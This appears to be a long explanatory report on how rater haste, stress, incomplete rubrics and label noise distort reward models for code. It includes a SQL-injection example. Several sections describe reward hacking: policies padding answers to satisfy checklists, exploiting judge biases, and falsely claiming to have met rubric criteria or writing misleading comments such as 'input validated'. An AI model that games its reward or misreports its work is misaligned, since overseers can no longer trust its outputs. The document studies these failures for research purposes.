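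A sample of this size could miss a modest loss of quality, and the conclusion covers only moderate pressure. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that every time limit lowers quality. People often spend some of their time unproductively, and a deadline may cut that time first. A rater comparing two short functions, one of which crashes on ordinary input, probably loses little by having five minutes instead of ten. But five minutes may not be enough to trace an unfamiliar program of several hundred lines.

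Severe tiredness had a much larger effect in *Need for Sleep* (2018), a study of novice programmers by Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues. They gave 45 undergraduates a programming task after 23 of them had stayed awake all night. The sleepless group's programs were about half as good, judged by whether they worked correctly. The students who stayed up had agreed to do so, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The students were also writing code rather than comparing it, and few raters will be as tired as someone who has missed a night's sleep.

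Neither experiment involved preference labels. To measure how a time limit affects a reward model, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to shorter or longer limits, have them judge the same pairs of programs, and train a separate reward model on each set of labels. No one appears to have published such a study for code. One well-known experiment gave evaluators ten minutes to check each program, but it did not vary the limit. A shorter limit would probably lead the reward model to give more weight to comments and layout, because raters can notice these even when they have no time to trace a program. The size of the effect is harder to predict, and it could be small if raters who have plenty of time miss most of the same bugs.

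### Strained and inconsistent raters

Time pressure might make raters' choices more erratic, or it might push many raters towards the same kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk address the second possibility. They suggest that raters under lasting stress may come to prefer different answers from those they would otherwise choose, and they work out what would follow for the trained model.

The calculation is short. Let p₀ be the probability that an unstressed rater prefers one answer, δ the change in that probability under stress, and f the share of labels that stressed raters produce. The reward model then sees an average preference of

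p = p₀ + f · δ

With f = 20%, δ = 15 percentage points and p₀ = 50%, the average is 53%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.12 in the Bradley–Terry model. If training a policy on that reward reaches its theoretical optimum, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer, relative to the other, by exp(0.12/β), where β is the penalty constant from Lambert's formula. The odds rise by 13% when β is 1 and more than triple when β is 0.1. A weak penalty could therefore make a barely visible bias in the labels quite visible in the policy's output.

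The same arithmetic would apply to haste. If hurried raters produced a fifth of the labels and chose heavily commented programs 65% of the time instead of 50%, the overall rate would again be 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't bring that rate back to 50%.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the three-point shift, but makes it harder to distinguish from chance.

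The paper shows that if stress shifts preferences in a consistent direction, averaging won't remove the shift, and a reward model that fits the labels will learn it. Whether stress does this to raters is still a hypothesis. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate or label harmful content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect distressed raters to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation, a shift that has nothing to do with code. They propose a pilot study with 200 prompts and three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model, but say it couldn't show whether raters' stress caused any pattern it found. Testing directly whether preferences change with exposure to distressing material would require records that only the companies have.

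*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that erratic raters can change the outcome. It uses *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The raters judged requests to a chatbot, not its answers, and never chose between two programs.

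According to their abstract, this filtering moves average ratings by more than 13 points. In the analysis, however, that figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, with the more consistent half judging prompts to be more harmful. Dropping one half would move the overall average by less than that.

It is also unclear whether the removed raters were unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues call a rater inconsistent if the rater's scores vary a lot within a theme relative to how much they vary overall. But a rater who sees a real difference between a mild and a severe request on the same theme will also give widely varying scores. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, keeping only the consistent half of raters flipped 17 verdicts, compared with 11 when keeping only the inconsistent half. Some prompts are probably so close to the dividing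 line that almost any change of raters would flip their verdicts.

Other cases in the paper are harder to dismiss. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Inconsistencies persisted even among raters who had passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They expect preferences to be steadier when one answer is clearly better than the other, as it often is with code.

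## What happens when the rating instructions leave something out?

A rater with plenty of time still has to decide what makes one program better than another. Projects answer part of that question with a *rubric*, a set of written criteria for scoring answers. Many projects now give the same rubric to a *judge model*, a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a human rater. No rubric covers everything, so the rater or judge model has to fill in the rest.

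### The forms a rubric takes

The simplest rubric asks for one overall choice between two answers, as NVIDIA's did for HelpSteer3. Other projects ask for separate scores, perhaps from 1 to 5, for correctness, readability and so on. A project can also write a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, often for a single prompt, such as "the menu opens when the user clicks it". The usual checklist score is a weighted share:

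score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Separate scores and checklists preserve the reasons for a judgement. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reader can work out which answer the rubric favours from both answers' scores on each criterion, but can't work backwards from the choice to the criteria. A label that records only that program B won doesn't show whether it won on correctness or on layout.

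*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a checklist for web pages that averages 25.9 items per task. About 38% of the items concern whether the page works, and the rest cover content, visual quality, layout, ease of use and technical matters. No category is named for security. The paper reports that well-designed rubrics made human evaluators agree more often, partly by making them less likely to prefer pages that looked impressive but didn't work.

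Judge models using these checklists ranked eight coding models much as people did. The published correlations imply that the two rankings agree on the order of 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models. But when comparing individual answers, the judges matched the human verdict only 34% to 41% of the time, though ties may account for some of the mismatch. Training depends on the scores of individual answers, so a rubric that ranks models well may still be a poor guide for training a policy.

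### Missing, conflicting and vague criteria

If a rubric has no criterion for security, a rater comparing two programs can't count a difference in security for either one. If the rubric does mention readability, the rater prefers the more readable program, no matter how dangerous it is. When the programs don't differ on anything the rubric mentions, the rater chooses by personal taste.

Criteria can also conflict. One program may handle more unusual inputs while another is easier to follow, and a rubric that lists both robustness and simplicity doesn't specify which program is better. Raters then have to set their own priorities, unless the instructions rank the criteria, as NVIDIA's did for correctness and clarity.

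Other criteria are too vague to apply consistently. NVIDIA asked raters whether code had enough comments to be readable, but developers disagree about how many are enough. A vague criterion is also easy to satisfy without serving its purpose, as *RubricArmor* (2026) argues about rubrics written by language models. A program could meet "handles errors" by catching every error and ignoring it. A rater in a hurry will probably check only whether the error-handling block exists, because that takes seconds.

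*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude annotators have in applying written principles. They have none when every principle favours the same answer, but they need it when principles conflict or when none clearly favours one answer. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which summarises this work, says that such cases make up a large share of alignment data. Annotators sometimes disagree even when all the principles favour one answer. The standard they apply can therefore differ considerably from the written one.

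Writing a complete rubric is not realistic. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the problem to drafting contracts, which are also routinely incomplete. People sometimes leave gaps in a contract on purpose because they expect a third party with better information to fill them later. But a rater who has to fill a gap in a rubric, with five minutes and nobody to ask, usually knows less about what the developers want than its writers do.

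### One pair under two rubrics

Suppose an online shop needs a function that lists a customer's orders, sorted by a column that the user picks. Program A is short:

```python
def orders(db, customer, sort_by):
    query = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '{customer}' ORDER BY {sort_by}"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Program B is longer:

```python
SORTABLE = {"date", "total"}

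def orders(db, customer, sort_by):
    if sort_by not in SORTABLE:
        raise ValueError("cannot sort by " + sort_by)
    query = f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? ORDER BY {sort_by}"
    return db.execute(query, (customer,)).fetchall()
```

Program A is open to SQL injection. An attacker who enters `' OR '1'='1` as the customer's name gets every customer's orders. Program B sends the name separately from the query, so the database treats it as data. Column names can't be sent separately, so B also checks the column against a list of permitted ones, and this check accounts for most of its extra length.

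A rater traces both programs with an ordinary name, finds that both work, and scores them from 1 to 5 on each criterion:

| Criterion | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | 5 |
| Readability | 5 | 4 |
| Concision | 5 | 3 |
| **Total without security** | **15** | **12** |
| Security | 1 | 5 |
| **Total with security** | **16** | **17** |

Adding security changes the label from A to B only because this rater noticed the vulnerability. A rater who missed it and gave both programs 5 for security would still prefer A, by 20 to 17. That could happen often, since the developers in Liu and colleagues' study identified the safer program by majority vote in fewer than a quarter of pairs.

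Suppose A has a security vulnerability, but 90% of raters choose it over B when the rubric omits security. Suppose also that when the rubric includes security, raters who notice the vulnerability choose B and the others choose as before. If 30% notice, A still receives 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the labels. More than 44% have to notice before most labels favour B. A's Bradley–Terry score is about 2.2 points higher than B's without the security criterion, and 0.5 points higher with it if 30% of raters notice the vulnerability. If 90% notice, B's score is 2.3 points higher than A's.

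A reward model trained on many labels from the rubric without security would learn that checks on user input lower a program's score, because they add lines and the rubric gives no credit for them. A policy trained on that reward would tend to leave them out. If the rubric includes security and most raters notice the vulnerabilities, the reward model can learn that separating data from the query raises the score. But it could instead learn only that longer programs with more checks score higher. To rule that out, the data would have to include short, safe programs rated above long, unsafe ones.

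### Why optimisation can erode what the reward omits

Leaving security out of a rubric could do more damage as training continues. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this problem with a mathematical model in which people value several attributes but the reward depends on only some of them. The attributes share limited resources, so once those are fully used, improving one means giving up some of another.

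They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were not, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the state would not be final.

This example adapts one they give for content recommendation. Let *r* be readability, which the reward includes, and *s* security, which it omits. The limit on resources is r² + s² ≤ 100, and the true value of the code is r + s. A policy starts at r = 4 and s = 8, for a total of 12. Some resources are unused, so training can raise r to 6 without lowering s, which brings the total to 14. Beyond that point, raising r means lowering s. The total peaks at about 14.1, when both are about 7.1, and then falls to 10 at r = 10 and s = 0, which is worse than where the policy started.

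Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum isn't always harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, this requires that pushing any attribute far enough leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and that the omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains. Diminishing returns help create these conditions. Once code is easy to read, making it more readable adds little, but the policy will still give up security to do so.

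The argument also assumes that people value every attribute, that the reward function stays fixed, that the reward keeps rising with the attributes it includes, and that optimisation continues to the limit. Developers usually stop much earlier, and the KL penalty in RLHF limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. But for code, the most doubtful assumption is that improving one attribute comes at the expense of others.

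Program A has an ordinary bug as well as a vulnerability. It fails for a customer named O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the quoted name early and breaks the query. Sending the name separately, as B does, fixes both problems. A reward for correctness alone would therefore improve security here, if somebody tests a name like O'Brien. The proof doesn't apply here because the policy can't give up this piece of security without losing correctness.

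The check on the column name has no such protection. Honest users pick real columns, so the check makes no difference to their results, and a reward for correctness and concision favours removing it. Omitting a quality from the reward is therefore most dangerous when ordinary use seldom depends on that quality. A policy that learned to write such checks from existing code may keep writing them if nothing in the reward discourages them.

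Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the optimiser can hold the omitted attributes constant, every increase in reward is a real improvement. Alternatively, people can keep updating the reward to cover whatever they care about most at that point. This second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the steps are small and the optimiser gives up omitted attributes only in exchange for rewarded ones. The KL penalty is a crude version of the first remedy, because it discourages useful changes along with harmful ones.

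### How policies exploit a checklist

In recent experiments, a judge model marks each criterion in a rubric, and the total becomes the reward. Most of this work uses medical or scientific questions, not code. The reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

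They trained language models on both kinds of question and had three stronger models regrade the answers. At regular intervals they looked at the criteria the training judge had newly begun to mark as met. With a weak judge, the share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. The weak judge often gave credit for half of a two-part criterion, or for a claim the answer never stated. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

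But a better judge didn't make up for what the rubric left out. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Mahmoud and colleagues say this imbalance may explain the result, but they did not test this by changing the weights.

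*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion, which lets a policy make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. After a policy was trained on medical checklists, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physicians' criteria held out of training. When told only that a baby had a fever, the policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

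The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to see how each change affected the reward. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the trained policy's answers by 42% did not restore the physicians' score. A stronger KL penalty restored it, but only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

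Rubric training doesn't always have this effect. On writing tasks, two judge models working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy. On science questions, one judge preferred the trained policy in nearly every pair, while the other preferred the untrained model in about 90%. This disagreement is also a reason for caution about Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, which relies on judge models too.

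Some policies claim to have met criteria that they haven't. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. When the researchers then told the judge to give no credit for such claims and to quote supporting text, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A comment such as "input validated" could mislead a judge in the same way when the code contains no validation.

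A policy may also take a long time to find a weakness or never find it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. Policies learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments on instruction following and health, starting between steps 68 and 478. They tended to start earlier when the favoured feature was already relatively common in good answers. If the same holds for code, policies would quickly find a judge's bias towards comments, because good programs often have them.

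### Do longer or adaptive rubrics help?

Adding criteria alone is not enough. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics had about 26 items per prompt, as many as the Qwen Team's checklists. If 26 items count equally, program A loses less than 4% of the score for its vulnerability, and it can make up the loss by meeting one more criterion, perhaps with an extra comment.

Grouping the criteria limits these trades. The method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it, and adds a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care. If "returns the right orders" and "resists SQL injection" formed one group, A would get no credit for either. In medicine, the method raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, but the untrained model scored lower on the checklist criteria, at 26.6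 against 35.0.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ignored a random selection of rubric criteria at each training step so that no shortcut would earn a reward every time. On science questions, a stronger judge's score for the policy trained without dropout fell 21.5 points from its peak by the end of training. Dropping about half the criteria at each step reduced the fall to 16.4 points.

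Adaptive rubrics change with the policy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) draws new criteria from comparisons of answers during training, and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over fixed human-written rubrics on benchmarks of general ability. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the rubric when its scores stop separating good answers from bad ones. This method outperformed the best method with a fixed update schedule on all eight tasks. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model for research tasks with evolving rubrics, and adds rules against new tricks as they appear.

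These methods can add a criterion only after a person or, more often, a judge model detects a difference that matters. If the judge comparing programs A and B misses the vulnerability, the new criteria won't cover it either.

### Rubric rewards for code

The Qwen Team's first judges used a rubric to score web pages from screenshots, and some versions also used the source code. The team found that policies trained on those scores gamed the rubric by writing more and more CSS and JavaScript, the languages that control a page's appearance and behaviour, because longer code raised the score.

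The team then built a judging system in which one model plans a series of clicks and key presses on the page, a browser carries them out, and a judge model scores the code together with recordings of the result. Policies trained with this judge achieved higher test scores, and their code stayed about the same length. In a separate experiment, the team used the new judge to select the best of four answers for further training, and a model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. That result compares the model before and after this training, so it doesn't show how much better the new judge is at selecting answers than the old judges.

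Other projects combine rubrics with the results of running code. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes StitchCUDA, in which code that meets the criteria only superficially and doesn't work earns no net reward. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained on test outcomes and on a rubric for how it approaches a task, with criteria such as reproducing a fault and checking the fix. The developers based the rubric on failures in real attempts, which is a practical way to find missing criteria. But the model they first used as a judge didn't follow the rubric strictly, so they had to train another.

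*PrismaCoder* (2026) gives zero to any program that fails to run or display its output, and applies the rubric only to the rest. This prevents a policy from earning points for broken code with good comments. Program A would still pass this check because it runs without error for most customers.

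## Which rating errors average out, and which does the reward model learn?

Raters mislabel training data when they miss bugs, hurry, or rely on their own taste where the rubric gives no guidance. The number of wrong labels is a poor predictor of how much they harm the reward model. A *random error*, such as clicking the wrong button, is unrelated to the features of the two answers. A *systematic error* consistently favours a particular feature, such as tidy layout. A reward model can recover the right ranking from data with many random errors, but it learns a systematic error just as it learns a real preference.

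### Random errors shrink the score gap

Suppose careful raters would choose program A over program B with probability p, and chance slips then flip a share e of all labels. A recorded label favours A either because the rater meant A and didn't slip, or because the rater meant B and did:

observed share for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed share is 0.74. The Bradley–Terry score gap falls from ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05.

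Subtracting one half from both sides shows why the order survives:

observed share − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

When e is below one half, the factor (1 − 2e) is positive, so the program that careful raters prefer still gets most of the labels. At one half, the observed share is 50% for any pair of programs.

More labels make up for the lost precision. In the example, a single label favours A 74% of the time, the majority of five labels 89% of the time, and the majority of 25 more than 99% of the time. But the number of labels needed rises steeply with e. For two programs of nearly equal appeal, reaching a given level of certainty takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without errors. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% error, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

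Extra labels don't restore the size of the gap. If every careful rater would choose A, the gap would grow without limit on error-free labels, but with 20% of labels flipped it levels off at ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. Random errors therefore compress the largest differences most, such as the one between a program that works and one that never runs. The policy still moves in the right direction, but less far. With a KL penalty constant of 1, training to the theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of A relative to B by 9 on clean labels and by 2.8 on the noisy ones.

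Developers who know e can undo the shrinkage by solving for p, which here gives (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a training loss that uses the same correction. The correction divides by 1 − 2e, so it fails at 50% error, where the labels carry no information.

Some of the inconsistency in human ratings probably belongs in this category. Ghafouri and colleagues found people who had scored two closely similar prompts at least 15 points apart, both in PluriHarms and in PRISM, another collection of human ratings.

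### Systematic errors can reverse the ranking

Now suppose every pair contains a plain program that works and a tidy program with a bug. A rater spots the bug with probability d and then chooses the correct program. A rater who misses it chooses the tidy program 90% of the time. The correct program's share of the labels is

d + 0.1(1 − d)

At d = 0.6 this is 0.64, so the reward model ranks the correct program higher. At d = 0.4 it is 0.46, so the reward model ranks the buggy program higher. The break-even point is about 0.44, as in the SQL injection example, which uses the same arithmetic. Below that point, more labels make the mistake more likely. At d = 0.4, a majority of 25 labels favours the buggy program about 66% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 labels does so more than 99% of the time.

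Missing the bug isn't enough to cause this reversal. If raters who miss it choose the tidy program with probability t, the break-even point is

d = 1 − 1/(2t)

This gives 0.44 when t is 0.9, 0.17 when t is 0.6, and zero when t is 0.5. If raters who saw no difference chose at random, the ranking would be right with enough labels even if only one rater in twenty spotted the bug. The ranking reverses because nearly all the raters who miss the bug make the same choice.

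The overall error rate doesn't reveal the problem either. Take a dataset in which the correct program is the plain one in half of the pairs and the tidy one in the other half, and let d be 0.4. The correct program gets 46% of the labels when it is plain and 94% when it is tidy, so 30% of all labels are wrong. Compare this with 30% random flips of otherwise perfect labels:

| | Random flips | Shared habit |
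|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels overall | 30% | 30% |
| Labels for the correct program when it is plain | 70% | 46% |
| Labels for the correct program when it is tidy | 70% | 94% |
| Score added for being correct | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Score added for being tidy | 0 | 1.46 |

The last two rows assume that the reward model adds a fixed amount for each quality, which fits these shares exactly. With random flips, the reward model learns to reward only correctness, though a little weakly. A policy gains more reward by tidying a buggy program than by fixing it when raters have the shared habit.

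### Harder code gets worse labels

Both calculations use one error rate for every pair, but raters make more mistakes on some code than on other code. In the study by Liu and colleagues, developers picked the worse program more often when judging efficiency than correctness. Reviewers in the study by Braz and colleagues missed the unchecked negative number far more often than the SQL injection.

Suppose raters choose the wrong program in 5% of pairs where the bug is obvious and in 40% of pairs where it is subtle. The score gap is 2.94 for the obvious bug and 0.41 for the subtle one, so the policy gets about seven times as much reward for avoiding the obvious bug, even if the subtle one would do more harm. If avoiding the subtle bug makes the code slightly less attractive to raters, the policy may earn more reward by leaving it in. A majority vote of three raters picks the right program in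 99% of the obvious pairs but only 65% of the subtle ones, and reaching 99% on the subtle pairs would take more than a hundred raters per pair.

A correction that assumes a single error rate fails here. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the average error rate is 22.5%. At that rate, the formula for random errors gives a probability of 1.32 for the obvious pairs, which is impossible, and 0.68 for the subtle pairs, where the true value is 1. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate flipping probability for each item, partly from how confidently the model being trained separates the two answers.

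Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, express the same problem in terms of the training loss. If the label on an item is wrong with probability ρ, the expected loss on that item is

(1 − ρ) × loss against the true label + ρ × loss against a wrong label

When ρ is high, the wrong label has the greater influence on training. Pan and colleagues say that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. This is plausible, but they don't measure it.

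Error rates above 50% do occur. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences with the built-in reward in two datasets from a simulated robot hand that handles a pen. The raters disagreed with the reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random mistakes alone wouldn't be expected to cause disagreement above 50%, so the raters may have judged something that the reward doesn't measure. A developer without a known reward for comparison couldn't detect this disagreement.

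### What happens when researchers flip labels

Researchers can study label errors by starting with labels they trust and corrupting a known share. They usually pick pairs at random and swap which answer is labeled better, a procedure that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as standard. This tests the effect of random error but not systematic error.

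In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model to supply the correct labels for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. A smaller language model wrote eight answers per prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs and labelled with a chosen share of errors. They then trained the smaller model on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model, and counted how often the large reward model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

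Below 30% error, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still won more than half the time, but at 50%, training made it worse. The accelerating loss fits the formula for the number of labels needed, which gives four times as many at 45% error as at 40%.

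Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of error matters and the type doesn't, because three types of error did similar harm at the same rate. The first type flips labels at random. The second makes mistakes likelier when the two answers are close in quality, and the third adds random noise to each answer's score, which also matters most in close calls. Raters who miss a subtle bug, however, can choose the wrong program even when the other is much better. The conclusion also doesn't extend to raters who prefer tidy code, because none of the three types consistently favours a feature.

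The reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seem even more tolerant. They learn from preferences graded from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Replacing a quarter of the grades with random ones didn't lower their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and they still learned something useful with half replaced. This is less surprising than it looks, because a random grade favours the right answer about as often as the wrong one, so replacing half of the grades reverses only about a quarter of the preferences.

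The paper also reports that "systematic shift noise" had almost no effect, even when it was applied to every label. This noise moves a grade by one step on the scale, for example from "significantly better" to the next grade down. Such a shift usually leaves the same answer ahead and doesn't favour any feature of the answers, so it differs from a taste for tidy code that raters share. The results are weak evidence about code, because even without added noise, 35 of the paper's 36 reward models scored between 48% and 57% on the code section of RM-Bench, little better than guessing.

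Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained a language model with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons between an assistant's answers. In one condition they flipped labels at random, and in the other they flipped labels by length to favour shorter answers. They then measured how often the trained model's implied scores ranked the preferred answer in a test pair higher.

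| Flipped labels | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 62.3% |
| 40%, at random | 57.0% |
| 10%, favouring shorter answers | 51.7% |

Flipping 10% of labels in favour of short answers did more damage than flipping 40% at random, and left the model barely better than guessing. At flip rates of 20% and above, a training method designed to tolerate noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO on the length-based errors. Some of the damage may be specific to length, because the flips would also have cancelled a useful cue if people's original choices in this dataset lean towards longer answers. The scores come from a policy trained with DPO, so results might differ for a separate reward model.

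### A bias from a few hundred pairs

A systematic error can have a large effect even if it is rare in the dataset. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed this by adding a preference for formatting to a reward model's training data.

The researchers began with about 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had graded chatbot answers, and deleted the samples that contained the format they wanted to study, either bold text or lists. They then took answers with the format, made copies without it, and labelled the formatted version as better. They mixed a small number of these pairs into the training data and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. They tested it on 200 pairs of answers for each format, identical except for the formatting. A model with no bias would choose the formatted version in about half of the pairs.

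| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The bold and list results come from separate reward models. A 0.70% share is at most about 500 pairs. The test used only 200 pairs, so the 57.5% preference for bold text in the unbiased data could be partly chance, but a rise to 88% is too large to be due to chance.

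So few pairs could have this effect because the format had been removed from the other 99% of the data. A reward model learns how much to reward a feature from comparisons in which the two answers differ on that feature, and here the preference was the same in all of them. Flipping five hundred labels at random across the dataset would have made almost no difference.

Real data is rarely so one-sided. Zhang and colleagues also analysed 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the others. When only one answer had bold text, that answer must have won at least 63% of the time. Some of those answers probably deserved to win on content, but if a reward model's training attributed the whole difference to formatting, the model would add about half a point for bold text.

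The experiment used chat answers, not programs. It suggests that a reward model for code could learn raters' habit of favoring one narrow feature, such as type annotations, from a few hundred labels if the rest of the data seldom varied on that feature. Many examples of good programs without the feature should weaken the effect, though the experiment didn't test how many are needed.

### How noisy are public datasets?

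Published estimates of label noise differ enormously, partly because few of them check the labels against anything independent. Gao and colleagues collected figures from earlier work, including 19% to 37% for human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five public datasets with one automatic method:

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Estimated noise |
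|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The method uses Cleanlab, a software package that flags labels that look wrong given a model's predictions. The estimated noise is the share of labels Cleanlab flags, so it measures how well the labels fit a learned pattern.

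The figure for HH-RLHF probably overstates the errors for another reason. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons in the training data, which suggests that they treated each answer as a separate item. But a chosen answer may only be the better of two bad ones, so a model given only that answer may predict "rejected" even though the rater made no mistake. HelpSteer's labels come from ratings of individual answers and don't have this problem, so the two figures aren't comparable.

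Another method gives quite different results for the same data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored both answers in each pair with an independent reward model, which disagreed with the recorded preference in 20% to 30% of pairs in datasets including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, compared with Pan and colleagues' estimates of 3.6% and 6.1%. Part of the disagreement in HelpSteer may come from pairs of nearly equal quality, which the study found to be common there. Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset of code preferences, appeared less affected, but agreement with a reward model doesn't prove that the dataset's labels are correct.

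Checking labels one by one can also miss contradictions between them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF that compares neighbouring records to find labels that imply opposite preferences. The audit confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the 8,500 pairs that an automatic measure had flagged, and identified 3,873 flawed records. In some, the rater had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. Filters that scored each record alone missed more than 99% of the flawed records.

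None of these methods reliably finds an error that most raters share. In the example of the tidy, buggy programs, 54% of labels favour the buggy program when d is 0.4. A model trained on those labels learns to score tidy programs higher, so the labels that disagree with it are those of the careful raters who found the bug. Deleting them would lower the estimated noise but make the reward model worse. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their noise filter may fail when errors look like a systematic pattern. A low noise estimate, such as HelpSteer's 3.6%, is therefore better evidence that labels are consistent than that they are accurate.

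### Can a reward model be more accurate than its raters?

A reward model needn't copy its raters' mistakes if those mistakes are random. It learns from thousands of labels at once, so it can pick up the pattern that most of them follow and disregard the rest. For example, if each label is right 74% of the time and the mistakes are unrelated to the programs, a reward model with enough similar examples can rank nearly every pair correctly.

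In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF labels in different random orders, then averaged how much higher the models scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. For about 25% of the pairs, the models scored the rejected answer higher on average, even though they had been trained on the rater's label for that pair.

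To check whether the raters or the reward models were right, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a separate validation set. They sorted the pairs by the reward models' average score gap and divided them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the group where the reward models most strongly backed the rater, 54.4% where the gap was near zero, and 16.4% where they most strongly contradicted the rater.

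They also divided the training set into ten parts by score gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two parts whose labels were least supported by the original models' scores did worse than guessing on the validation set. Models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels in the first two parts and retraining improved the results markedly.

The poor result before flipping isn't independent proof that the labels were wrong, because the researchers selected those pairs for having labels that contradicted the general pattern. A model trained only on them would probably contradict it too. GPT-4's agreement with the reward models is stronger evidence, though GPT-4 may share some of the raters' preferences, including one for well-formatted answers.

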